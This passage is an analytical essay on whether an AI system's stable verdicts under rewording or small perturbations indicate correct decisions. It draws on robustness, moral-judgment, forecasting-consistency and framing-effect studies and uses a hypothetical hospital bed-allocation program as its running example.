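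They also prove that finding an aligned measure of similarity is as hard as solving the original problem. With such a measure and one correctly decided example for each possible verdict, anyone could decide a new case correctly by copying the verdict of the nearest example. A perfect measure of similarity between patients' files, together with those examples, would therefore determine the right decision for every file. An imperfect measure may still be good enough over short distances.

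Even for pictures, it is hard to say how small a change must be to leave the right answer the same. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, a standard limit that verification benchmarks also use. The classifier got 2,629 of 10,000 altered pictures wrong. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 judged that 727 of these no longer fitted their original label. In 39 per cent of the 727, most of the human judges chose the same label as the classifier, because the picture now clearly showed something else. A classifier with a certificate for all 10,000 pictures at this limit would have to keep the original label for every one, including these 727. The figure of 727 is rough, since it depends on so few judges.

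*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 follow-up, reports that a classifier can become fairly resistant to both failures if it trains on both kinds of altered picture at the same time, instead of one after the other. The paper also criticises the program that earlier researchers used to alter digits for not reliably determining what the new picture shows. That criticism doesn't apply to the agreement rates of Tramèr and colleagues, who took their labels from people.

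### Words that change the meaning

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the same trade-off in language. They trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. During training they randomly replaced words with synonyms, a method that supports certificates against such replacements. They then attacked the models with synonyms, which should not change the answer, and with antonyms, which usually should.

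The success rate of synonym attacks on BERT fell from 36 to 11 per cent, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56 to 63 per cent. For RoBERTa, the synonym rate fell from 31 to 10 per cent and the antonym rate rose from 56 to 67 per cent. One antonym attack changed "employers" to "employee" in a sentence about who was still driving, and BERT remained 99.5 per cent confident that the altered sentence followed from one about employers. Accuracy on unaltered sentences barely changed for BERT and fell by about 1.6 points for RoBERTa, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed most of the damage.

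Chen and colleagues then trained the models to give a sentence and its synonym version similar representations, and to give a sentence and its antonym version very different ones. In the better version of this method, antonym attacks succeeded about a third of the time and synonym attacks 26 to 28 per cent of the time. Both rates are lower than with ordinary training, but the synonym rate is much higher than with training on synonyms alone. Some antonyms don't change the right answer, so the true rate of excessive invariance is somewhat lower than the antonym figures.

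In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short descriptions of actions by altering a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They also gave both versions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained on participants' answers in psychology experiments.

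| Original and reworded action | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon / running the course, in order to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

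The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original wordings, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded versions. The rewording moved people's average rating by 2.20 points per scenario, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for CENTAUR.

Human ratings don't establish which answers are correct, and people disagreed with one another more about many of the reworded actions, some of which were deliberately odd. But running a marathon course in order to win clearly isn't cheating. The evidence is weaker for Llama and CENTAUR. Their ratings of the two versions correlated more strongly than people's did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. A second test did find that their ratings changed differently from people's. None of the four models was among the strongest even in 2025,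 so the results don't show how current models would do.

### Context that may or may not matter

It isn't always as clear as in the marathon example whether a verdict should change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) studied three kinds of context that psychologists know to shift human verdicts. They started from 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. Some variations spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, some described the victims' suffering vividly, and some replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

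Nearly all of the 22 models tested became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted by similar amounts but for different reasons. Family ties moved them most, by 12.2 points, followed by suffering at 10.5 and good consequences at 8.3. Good consequences had the largest effect on most models.

A model could also agree with people on the original dilemmas but diverge from them on the variations, or the reverse. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small model, agreed with people on only 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, yet the correlation between its shifts and theirs was 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering. Llama-3.1-70B agreed on 45 per cent, and its correlation for suffering was −0.12. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could plausibly be due to chance, and most of the correlations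 in the paper's main comparison are below that.

A model's judgments shouldn't always shift the way people's do. A parent may have good reason to break a rule for their own child, but a hospital program that gave beds to the doctors' relatives would be corrupt. Sauter and Schirmer therefore developed a way to raise or lower this sensitivity by adjusting a model's internal activity. They suggest that a model used for legal work may need less of it than a personal assistant.

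### Errors that repeat every time

GPT-4o-mini rated running the marathon course at about −3.9 in each of ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Anyone who took agreement between runs as a sign of reliability would have trusted that rating.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors on factual questions, where an answer key exists. They recorded a model's answer with randomness switched off. If it was wrong, they drew 15 more answers with some randomness and used a language model to compare their meanings. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

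They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions about science and general knowledge. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. The remaining errors therefore become harder to spot as models improve. Suppose, for illustration, that a small model makes 30 inconsistent and 10 self-consistent errors per 100 questions, and a large one makes 5 and 10. The large model is wrong much less often, but two thirds of its errors are repeated in every run, compared with a quarter of the small model's.

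Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across the four models and two sets of questions.

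| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| How much the meaning varies between runs | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability the model gave to its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The detector that compares runs does worst because a self-consistent error produces no variation. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so the detector often ranks them as more likely to be wrong than the errors, which is how its score can fall below 0.5. The hospital's plan to run each file 15 times and send split verdicts to the panel of doctors would miss the same kind of error, because the panel would never see files on which the program was consistently wrong.

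Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer to a second model and trained a detector on the internal activity of both, which raised the scores for self-consistent errors to between 0.81 and 0.93. This works because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But trained detectors need examples with known right answers, which a hospital can supply much more easily for clear cases than for disputed ones.

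### Whether stability costs accuracy

Stability doesn't guarantee right answers, and it might even reduce their number. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to the formula it fitted to one kind of attack, raising accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent roughly halves how much an attacker needs to change the pixels.

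Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the conflict between stability and accuracy can be unavoidable. In their model, each case has two possible answers, one of them right. One strong clue points to the right answer 95 per cent of the time. Many weak clues are each barely better than chance, but their average is right more than 99 per cent of the time. An adversary can shift every clue slightly, enough to reverse the average of the weak clues but not the strong clue.

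Take a classifier that gets 99 of 100 unaltered cases right. The strong clue is wrong in five of the 100, and the classifier can afford only one error, so in at least four of those five it has to go by the weak clues. The adversary now reverses the weak clues in the other 95 cases. To the classifier, these are indistinguishable from cases where the strong clue is wrong, so it goes by the weak clues in at least four fifths of them and gets those wrong. At most 19 of the 95 remain right. In general, if the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier errs on a share δ of unaltered cases, its accuracy under attack is at most

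p/(1 − p) × δ

A classifier that used only the strong clue would be right 95 per cent of the time with or without the adversary. The designer has to choose between them, however much training data there is.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real pictures aren't like this. In CIFAR-10, attacks are typically limited to changing each colour value by 0.031, but the two most similar training pictures with different labels are 0.21 apart. They found comparable gaps in three other collections, after setting aside a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

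Such gaps make a stable and accurate classifier possible. Suppose pictures from different categories are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier picks the category that contains the nearest picture. A picture that an adversary moves by less than r is still less than r from its own category and more than r from every other, so the label stays right. Yang and colleagues therefore blame the loss of accuracy on training methods. Classifiers trained for stability did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced this difference and improved accuracy.

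Their proof shows that such a classifier exists, but building it would require knowing every picture that belongs to each category. The proof also treats the original label as correct however the adversary alters the picture. In MNIST, the closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so the classifier would be stable against changes of up to about 0.37. Yet Tramèr and colleagues found that changes of 0.3 made people read a different digit in 21 of 100 attempts. The classifier would keep the original label for those pictures, and under the proof that label would count as correct.

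Patients can fall arbitrarily close to either side of the switch at p = 0.6333, so the hospital's decisions have no such gaps, and Yang and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to these decisions.

Later classifiers have reduced this loss of accuracy without removing it. The best one that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 got 93.68 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right and 73.71 per cent under attack, while the best classifiers without such protection got nearly all unaltered pictures right. The group predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent even with unlimited computing power, close to their estimate of human performance on the attacked pictures. Accuracy falls further when a proof is required, to 57 per cent in the 2026 verification benchmark for the same limit.

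The effect of training for stability on accuracy also depends on how much training data there is. Tsipras and colleagues found that such training improved accuracy when they had few training pictures, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they had many. A hospital with a few hundred past cases might therefore gain accuracy, while one with a large archive might lose some.

### Testing both kinds of change

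To test for excessive invariance, the hospital could take 100 files and make two copies of each. It would make one change to the first copy that should not affect the verdict, such as a synonym or a rounded temperature, and one change to the second that should alter it, such as a resistant infection or a refusal of treatment. Let K be the share of verdicts that the program keeps in the first set of copies, and R the share that it changes in the second.

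Neither K nor R means much alone. A program that always names A has K = 1 and R = 0, and one that tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. More generally, if a program ignores the file and names A with probability q, two of its verdicts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)² and differ with probability 2q(1 − q). These add up to 1, so K + R − 1 is zero on average, whatever the value of q. A program that responds perfectly scores 1 on this measure. The figures from Chun and Elkins's study of explicit rules give 0.971 + 0.822 − 1, or about 0.79.

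In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, altered versions of 50 programming problems. In one set they deleted more and more of the problem's text. In another they swapped a crucial word, for example "max" for "min", so that the old solution was no longer correct. They ran each answer against the tests for the original problem. After the deletions, 85 per cent of the answers still passed. After the swaps, only 54 per cent failed, and the rest still solved the old problem.

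Both figures need qualifying. Ismailov and Asanova say that the deletions removed 90 per cent of the text, but they describe deleting a tenth of the remaining text at each of ten steps, which removes only about 65 per cent. The function's name also often revealed the task. With a neutral name, the median pass rate after the heaviest deletions fell to 65 per cent. In the swaps, an answer can fail the old tests because the model adapted to the new problem or because it wrote a faulty program. The models already failed 8 to 15 per cent of unaltered problems, so the true rate of adaptation may be below 54 per cent. Versions of the models that reason at length before answering did no better on the swaps.

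Sorting the changes into the two sets takes moral judgment. The hospital would put a family tie to one of the doctors among the changes that should make no difference, although people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey gave such ties more weight than anything else. Doctors who disagree about whether age should count will put a change of age in different sets. They can leave disputed changes out, but then the test gives no information about them.

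A perfect score on both sets doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Suppose a programmer reverses a sign by mistake, so the program gives the bed to whichever patient would benefit less. Its verdicts don't change with synonyms or rounding, and it switches patients whenever a new fact changes which of them would benefit less. K and R both equal 1, but the wrong patient gets the bed every time. The hospital would discover the mistake only by comparing at least some of the original verdicts with decisions it already knows to be right.

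## When stability is evidence of correctness

Failing a stability test can prove that some of a program's verdicts are wrong, even when nobody knows which ones, though passing the test doesn't show that the verdicts are right.

### How much error a flip proves

Suppose a researcher writes two versions of each case, and both versions have the same single right answer. A procedure answers the two versions differently in a share f of the cases. In those cases it can be right about one version at most, so its accuracy over the pair is at most one half. In the remaining cases, a share of 1 − f, it may be right about both. Its average accuracy over all the versions is therefore at most

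(1 − f) × 1 + f × ½ = 1 − f/2

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit posts, retelling a post from another point of view changed the models' verdicts 24.3 per cent of the time. If each post and its retelling had the same single right answer, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong whenever they differed, so the models' average accuracy was at most 100 − 24.3/2, or about 87.9 per cent. The wrong verdicts could all be on the retellings, all on the original posts, or spread over both.

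This bound doesn't require subtracting self-disagreement, because a verdict that is wrong by chance is still wrong. But it fails if the retelling changed the right answer, which the new verdict labels may sometimes have done.

When f is zero, the upper bound on accuracy is 100 per cent, which rules nothing out. The program with the reversed sign has an f of zero and an accuracy of zero. If only two answers are possible, one must be right whenever the procedure gives both, so accuracy is also at least f/2. A program that flips in 40 per cent of cases must then be right between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, while one that never flips could have any accuracy.

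The same reasoning applies to more than two versions. If the hospital tests twelve versions of one file and the program names patient A in nine of them, at most nine of the twelve answers are right.

### When more than one answer is acceptable

The proof assumes that each case has a single right answer. Marmor's *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* (2004) looks at court decisions where this assumption fails. Suppose a fair sentence for a certain armed robbery is anything from 8 to 12 years, and no reason favours one figure in that range over another. If one court gives a robber 10 years and another gives 12 for a robbery that is the same in every relevant respect, neither sentence is wrong.

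Marmor describes two other ways reasons can leave a decision open. A court may have to choose between values that it can't rank, such as economic efficiency and environmental protection. Or it may have to apply a vague word to a borderline case, such as whether a teacher who exaggerates a struggling pupil's talent is being dishonest.

The accuracy bound is weaker if some cases have more than one acceptable verdict. If both verdicts were acceptable in half of the cases that flipped in the Reddit study, the guaranteed error would fall from about 12 per cent to about 6 per cent. Close cases are the most likely both to flip and to have more than one acceptable verdict, so the correction could be large.

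The second robber may still suspect that the judge was prejudiced against him, since nothing in the case explains the extra two years. Marmor agrees that equal sentences would help to dispel such suspicions, but considers this a weak reason for requiring them. Published reasons and appeals may work better, and a biased judge can nearly always find some difference between two cases. He also sees advantages in letting courts differ, since they can compare the effects of different decisions and respond to the preferences of different populations.

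The hospital has more reason to worry than Marmor's courts, because one program makes all its decisions. Suppose patients A and B have equally strong claims to the bed, but the program picks whichever patient's notes say "dyspnoea". If only the doctors at one clinic use that word, their patients will win every tie. This pattern is unfair even though no single verdict is wrong, and the hospital would find it by testing whether rewording the notes changes the program's decisions.

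### What a stable verdict adds

A verdict that survives rewording can still be evidence of correctness. How strong that evidence is depends on how often wrong verdicts survive too. Let c be the probability that a verdict is correct before the test, s the share of correct verdicts that are stable, and w the share of wrong verdicts that are stable. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a stable verdict is correct:

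P(correct | stable) = c·s ÷ (c·s + (1 − c)·w)

Suppose, for illustration, that the hospital's program is right 70 per cent of the time, and that 95 per cent of its correct verdicts and 60 per cent of its wrong ones are stable. Among 1,000 verdicts, 665 are correct and stable, and 180 are wrong and stable. A stable verdict is therefore correct with probability 665/845, or about 0.79.

An unstable verdict changes the probability of correctness much more than a stable one does. Of the unstable verdicts, 35 are correct and 120 are wrong, so the probability drops from 0.70 to 0.23. A hospital would gain more from using the test to pick out cases for its panel of doctors than from using it to reassure patients.

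Stability is evidence of correctness only if correct verdicts are more likely to be stable than wrong ones. If 95 per cent of the wrong verdicts were stable too, a stable verdict would be correct with probability 0.70, the same as before the test. If more than 95 per cent of them were stable, a stable verdict would be slightly less likely to be correct than an untested one.

Whether an error persists when the input changes slightly depends on its cause. If the program misreads one unusual phrase, a version of the input without that phrase will probably get a different verdict. But a false laboratory result, a bad formula or a prejudice learned from past decisions affects every version in the same way. When most errors have causes like these, wrong verdicts are about as stable as correct ones. The self-consistent errors of language models are an example.

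More rewordings don't solve this problem. In the hospital example, suppose that a wrong verdict with a shared cause survives each rewording 95 per cent of the time, as a correct one does, and that any other wrong verdict survives 20 per cent of the time. Slightly more than half of the errors must then have a shared cause for the overall survival rate of wrong verdicts to be 60 per cent. Ten rewordings would expose almost all the other errors, but a verdict that survived all ten would still have only a 0.81 probability of being correct.

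Someone who treated the ten rewordings as independent evidence would calculate a probability above 0.99 that the verdict is correct. That would be a mistake, because rewording the case doesn't always give a new chance to expose a wrong verdict. If the laboratory result contains an error, it is as hard to detect in the tenth version as in the first.

Finding the real values of s and w takes cases with known right answers. Forecasting supplies them, because events eventually settle the questions.

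### Consistency checks on forecasts

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) looked for errors in answers that nobody can yet mark. They used rules about how the right answers to related questions must fit together. One such rule is stability under rewording, since two wordings of the same question must have the same answer. Other rules limit how answers can differ. The probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 1, and the world record for the 100 metres can't get slower over time. If a model's answers break a rule, at least one of them is wrong.

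Fluri and colleagues put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each consistency violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it scored above 0.2. For reworded questions, a strong violation meant that the probabilities for two versions differed by more than 0.2.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
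| Rewording makes no difference | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Asking each question four times in identical wording showed that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations. GPT-4 did far better than the older model on the first three rules but only slightly better on the last, so a model could pass a rewording test and still fail a harder one.

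The models were then told to write out the opposite of each question and answer both together. GPT-4's strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent, but its strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 13 to 18 of 104 questions. The rise is small, but the result gives no evidence that training a model to pass one check makes it more consistent in general.

In a test closer to ethics, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether suspects should get bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it refused bail but then granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. People who disagree about the right bail decision can still agree that this is a mistake. Fluri and colleagues don't claim that the decisions for the other 95 per cent were right. They suggest that the model made few such mistakes because each suspect's file contained only a few facts, which makes it easy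 to apply a simple rule consistently.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) compared consistency with accuracy directly. It tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with different kinds of prompt. The models forecast the answers to 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 based on news articles, all of which had known answers by August 2024.

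They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. They measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, a trader could make a sure profit of about 0.01 from a forecaster who gives 50 per cent to an event and 60 per cent to its opposite. They set this profit as the limit for passing a check.

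The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score for some of the ten checks. A positive number means that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

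Together, the checks carry information about accuracy. But the rewording check, which is closest to the stability that designers want to prove for ethical decisions, was among the weaker ones. A second measure of inconsistency gave similar figures for the rewording check, 0.61 and 0.24.

Paleka and colleagues suggest that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. They also correlated the models' Brier scores with their error rates on college-level exam questions. The correlation was 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions, so the rewording check predicted accuracy about as well as an unrelated exam on one set of questions, and worse on the other. The study tested only a few forecasters and excluded any that did worse than always answering 50 per cent.

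A lazy forecaster shows why some checks may be better evidence than others. Someone who answers 50 per cent to everything never changes an answer when the wording changes, and always gives an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 1. The conditional check requires that

P(first event) × P(second event, given the first) = P(both events)

For the lazy forecaster, the left side is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.5, so it fails the check. This check has a lower w in Bayes' rule, so passing it is stronger evidence. The pattern isn't perfect, because the lazy forecaster also passes a check on the probability that two events both happen, and that check had correlations of 0.68 and 0.54.

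Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers until they were consistent with each other. The adjusted forecasts scored better on the consistency checks the program used, but they did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. If a model forecasts 40 per cent for one wording of a question and 60 per cent for another, averaging the two removes the conflict without adding information about the event.

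The hospital should expect the same if it trains its program to give matching answers to reworded files. Instability may reveal which of the program's verdicts are uncertain. The training will remove that warning and may leave the program just as likely to be wrong.

These results compare whole forecasters, so they don't show that a single forecast is more likely to be accurate if it stays the same when the question is reworded, which is what a doctor with one file would want to know.

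### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument from framing

Philosophers have argued about the same inference in human moral judgment. A framing effect is a change in people's judgments caused by a morally irrelevant change in how someone presents a case, such as the order of two stories. In 2008 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, meaning moral beliefs that people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in five steps:

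1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances where the intuitions are unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need confirmation from other beliefs before they are justified.
2. If intuitions are subject to framing effects, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. They are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So intuitions in those circumstances need confirmation from other beliefs.

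Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step for the sake of argument but objects to the second. Nobody demands that eyesight be perfectly reliable, so the existence of framing effects isn't enough to support that step. The effects must also be likely to determine what a person believes. Sinnott-Armstrong had said that a belief isn't justified if the believer should think it has as much as a 45 per cent chance of being wrong, but he hadn't estimated that chance from the experiments.

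Demaree-Cotton estimates how likely a judgment is to change by comparing groups that saw different frames. In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies to the buyer of his car about a defect. The buyer is a stranger in one version and a friend in the other. Among participants who read the stranger version first, 88 per cent rated the lie to the friend as worse, compared with 66 per cent of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton concludes that a participant had a 22 per cent chance of judging differently in the other order, and a 78 per cent chance of judging the same.

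Across all the significant effects Demaree-Cotton found in the literature, the average chance that a person would make the same judgment despite a small change of input was 80 per cent. She thinks this is probably good enough for an initial justification, and that everyday judgments may be even more stable, because most of the experiments used strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views.

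The calculation gives only the minimum number of changes. In the car example, 12 in 100 people didn't rate the lie to the friend as worse in the first order. If all 12 would do so in the second order, 34 others would have to change in the opposite direction to bring the total down to 66. The share who would change could be anything from 22 to 46 per cent. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong likewise argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparing different groups of people can't accurately show the extent of framing effects, and they test the same people under different frames instead.

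Demaree-Cotton also describes judgments that stay the same 80 per cent of the time as 80 per cent reliable, but a stable judgment can still be wrong. If 20 per cent of judgments change, the accuracy bound implies only that at least 10 per cent are wrong, and it sets no upper limit on error. This helps her case against Sinnott-Armstrong, because framing alone could prove an error rate of 45 per cent only if it changed 90 per cent of judgments. But it also makes the stability of the other 80 per cent weak evidence that they are right. Demaree-Cotton recognises this limit, saying that ruling out an objection to an intuition doesn't justify the intuition.

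She considers the possibility that several frames act at once outside the laboratory. If five frames each had an independent 20 per cent chance of changing a judgment, about two thirds of judgments would change under at least one of them. Nobody had tested whether frames combine in this way.

Demaree-Cotton also doubts that every frame is irrelevant. In one experiment, people considered whether someone must shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19 per cent said "you" must shoot and 53 per cent said "Jim" must. She suggests that people know more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and that this may matter morally. But among philosophers the figures were 36 per cent for "you" and 9 per cent for "Jim", a shift in the opposite direction. The same extra information seems unlikely to justify both shifts.

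### Whether expertise makes judgments steadier

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups, which suggests that instability does not come mainly from inexperience. One pair of cases contrasted taking a life vest from someone with failing to give them one. According to figures Demaree-Cotton collected, 38 per cent of philosophers judged the two equally good or bad when they read about taking the vest first, compared with 25 per cent when they read about failing to give it first. For academics in other fields, the shares were 42 and 23 per cent.

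By the time participants had judged both cases, they had all read the same two stories. If the comparison has a single right answer, the order of the stories can't change it, so these shifts aren't justified even if the first story gives readers something to think about when they reach the second.

The order of the stories also affected which general principles philosophers accepted afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. This principle was endorsed by 62 per cent of the philosophers who had read the side-effect stories first, compared with 46 per cent of those who had read the other stories first. If a philosopher cited the principle to defend a verdict, the order of the stories might therefore have influenced both the verdict and the philosopher's acceptance of the principle.

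Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested expertise under more favorable conditions. They gave well-known puzzles to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one puzzle, a disease is expected to kill 800 people, and participants choose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Other participants saw the same numbers described as deaths. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each question and were told to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case.

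Philosophers showed substantial framing and order effects, no smaller than those of the other academics, and the delay didn't reduce them. The effects were also no smaller among participants who said they were experts on these issues or had held a stable opinion before the experiment. So a person's report that their view is settled is poor evidence that it would survive a change of wording. The study covered only trolley problems and choices of this type, so the result may not extend to other kinds of case.

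### Asking the same people again

Unlike framing experiments, which change how a case is presented, some studies ask about the same case again on another day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani et al., 2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with only the order of the patients or of their features changed.

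The larger of two studies analysed 52 people who chose repeatedly between pairs of patients. A participant's stability on a pair was the share of their answers that named the patient they chose more often. Average stability was at least 99 per cent on three pairs meant to be easy, and 86 to 88 per cent on three meant to be controversial. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable on all six pairs, which suggests that instability isn't confined to a few erratic people.

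On the controversial pairs, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as waiting time and years of life gained, then scored the two patients in each pair with those weights. The closer the scores, the less stable the person's answers tended to be, so people waver near their own decision boundary, much as a program does.

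The same data show that a person's stability is weak evidence of correctness. On one controversial pair, average stability was 86.4 per cent, but 52.9 per cent of all answers named one patient and 47.1 per cent named the other. If only one patient was the right choice, at most 52.9 per cent of the answers were right, so many participants must have been consistently wrong. If either patient was an acceptable choice, as Marmor's argument allows, participants could disagree without anyone being wrong.

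These findings also show a limit on how closely any program can match human judgment, as Upreti and colleagues want ethical systems to do. On this pair, even a program that predicted every participant's usual choice would have matched only 86.4 per cent of their answers.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other. Simple models trained to predict a person's choices had error rates 5 to 16 per cent higher for the people whose answers and apparent decision rules changed most.

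Keswani and colleagues point out that a changed answer isn't always a mistake. Some participants took fewer features into account in later sessions, while others seemed to vary at random. On Monday someone may choose the patient with more years to gain, and on Thursday, after thinking about fairness, choose the one who has waited longer. If the second answer is better, the instability came from learning, and a program trained to reproduce Monday's answer would repeat a view the person has given up.

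Researchers can't tell from the choices alone why a participant's answers changed. A participant who has thought of a better argument can get the same stability score as one who has stopped paying attention.

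## What must be added before stability supports trust

Stability can extend a correct decision from one case to many others. Suppose a panel of doctors has reviewed patient A's file and agreed that A should get the bed. The hospital can then reason as follows:

- The program's decision is right for the reviewed file.
- The program makes the same decision for every file in the perturbation set.
- The right decision is the same for every file in the perturbation set.
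- Therefore the program's decision is right for every file in the perturbation set.

The argument is valid because, for any file in the set, the program selects A, and A is still the right choice. A single review can therefore cover billions of files that the doctors will never read.

The doctors establish that the reviewed decision is right, and a certificate proves that the program's decision stays the same for every input in a set. We must also assume that the right decision stays the same throughout that set, because a verifier examines only the program's behavior. Whether A should still get the bed if A's kidneys were slightly worse is a medical and moral question. The assumption can be a little weaker when several decisions are acceptable, since choosing A then only has to remain acceptable throughout the set.

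The assumption can be false even when the perturbations are clerical errors, because a certificate covers every file with certain contents, whether or not those contents are accurate. Suppose the true probability that A's infection will respond to drugs is 0.70, but a clerk enters 0.62. The typing mistake doesn't change the patient, so A should still get the bed. But another patient's probability may really be 0.62, which makes the expected benefit 0.572, and in that case B should get the bed. If the two files are otherwise identical, the program has to treat them the same way and will be wrong about one of the patients.

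Upreti and colleagues also call for a high correlation with human judgments, but this can't replace the review. The argument has to start from a particular correct decision, and a high correlation doesn't identify the cases in which the model is right. Their Theorem 4 requires a learning system to settle on one decision in each context as it gains experience, but that decision could be wrong.

### An audit of 200 cases

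Suppose the hospital audits its program on 200 past cases. A verifier certifies the decision in 165 of them, and the doctors find that 150 of those 165 decisions are correct. They then look for files in each perturbation set that call for a different decision, and find at least one in 12 of the 150 cases. (All figures for the audit are illustrations.)

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certified and correct, with the same right answer throughout the set | 138 | 69% |
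| Certified and correct, but a neighbouring file calls for a different decision | 12 | 6% |
| Certified but wrong | 15 | 7.5% |
| Not certified | 35 | 17.5% |

The hospital could truthfully advertise that 82.5 per cent of the audited decisions are provably stable. Certified accuracy, the share of decisions that are both certified and correct, is 75 per cent. The argument from reviewed cases covers 138 cases, or 69 per cent.

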